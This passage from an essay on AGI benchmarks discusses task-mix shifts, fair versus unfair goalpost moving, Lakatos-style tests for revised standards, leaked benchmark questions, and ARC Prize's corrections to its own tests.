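Somebody still has to decide where the sample comes from. The post recommends starting from a defined domain such as knowledge work. Even then, as Majumdar proves, a small change in the mix of tasks can reverse a verdict. Suppose a machine succeeds at 99% of tasks and the pass mark is 98%. People then take up a new activity that accounts for 2% of tasks, and the machine can't do it at all. Its success rate falls to

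$$0.98\times0.99\approx97\%,$$

and it fails. The damage has a limit, though, because an average success rate can't fall by more than the share of tasks that changed. If the mix changes by 1% a year, a machine that passes by five points is safe for about five years.

### When it is fair to move the goalposts

People who revise a standard after a machine meets it are often accused of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) notes that chess, once a proxy for thinking, became less important in debates about intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the Turing test in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade a task to a mere mechanical ability once a machine can do it, to keep humanity special.

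Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make the opposite charge. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence in a wide range of environments, and that people who announce its arrival have weakened the term to mean good benchmark results or economically useful work. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, adds that his own standard hasn't changed and that some people avoid setting one.

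Some of these accusations confuse different people's standards. Helen Toner points out that today's AI meets some people's definitions of AGI and falls well short of others'. Someone who says AI hasn't met her standard isn't moving it just because AI has met someone else's. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the same person or organisation has changed an earlier standard.

A written standard can be ambiguous too. The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 required a panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's charter compares AGI with humans at work, but it doesn't specify whether to use humans in 2019, when the two companies began working together, or humans at the time of the declaration, who may be using AI themselves. The panel could have reached either verdict, depending on which group it chose.

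#### Corrections and excuses

Some revisions correct a mistake about what a test measures. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that solving part of a problem reveals the rest of it. Chess seemed to require general thinking until a program succeeded by searching through possible moves, a method that doesn't work for vaguer problems. Similarly, cars that could drive themselves in ordinary conditions still had to handle emergency crews closing off a street. People had used chess as evidence of wider abilities, so it was reasonable to drop it once it turned out to be poor evidence of those abilities in machines.

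*Summits and Goalposts* (2026) proposes a test based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already seen. By analogy, a critic of AI who revises a standard should say what a machine would have to do next, because a critic who only explains why the latest success doesn't count is protecting a conclusion.

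This test is useful, but a critic could pass it by proposing a harder task every year, so it helps to give the revised benchmark to people as well. Suppose a machine scores 87 out of 100 on a benchmark with a pass mark of 85, and the median person also scores 87. Then 20 questions turn out to have leaked, and the machine got all of them right. Without those questions it has 67 out of 80, or 84%, and fails. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, the median person still scores about 87%, so the correction affects only the machine. If the designers instead raise the pass mark to 95, the machine fails, but so do most people. The designers may have a good reason to want a harder benchmark, but failing it doesn't show that the machine fell short of the typical person.

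ARC Prize's revisions look mostly like corrections. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle given to it as numbers. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. The model had evidently learned from a lot of ARC data, though Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell how much this raised its score. ARC Prize also risked being wrong about its third test by predicting that machines would still need more actions than people even when they could finish the games. In September it acknowledged that Astra had done better than it had expected.

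ARC Prize still writes the tests, revises them and interprets the results. Aguilera Briones warns that people can add or remove tasks after the fact, and that it is risky for whoever makes a claim to also choose the benchmark, though this doesn't make the result false. The tests of self-improvement and innovation that ARC Prize is considering will be a harder case, since most people can't improve an AI system or make a scientific breakthrough. Tasks that ordinary people find easy, such as making up a game for a bored child, will fit Chollet's rule, but a machine could fail tasks that require a talented researcher and still be an AGI by that rule.
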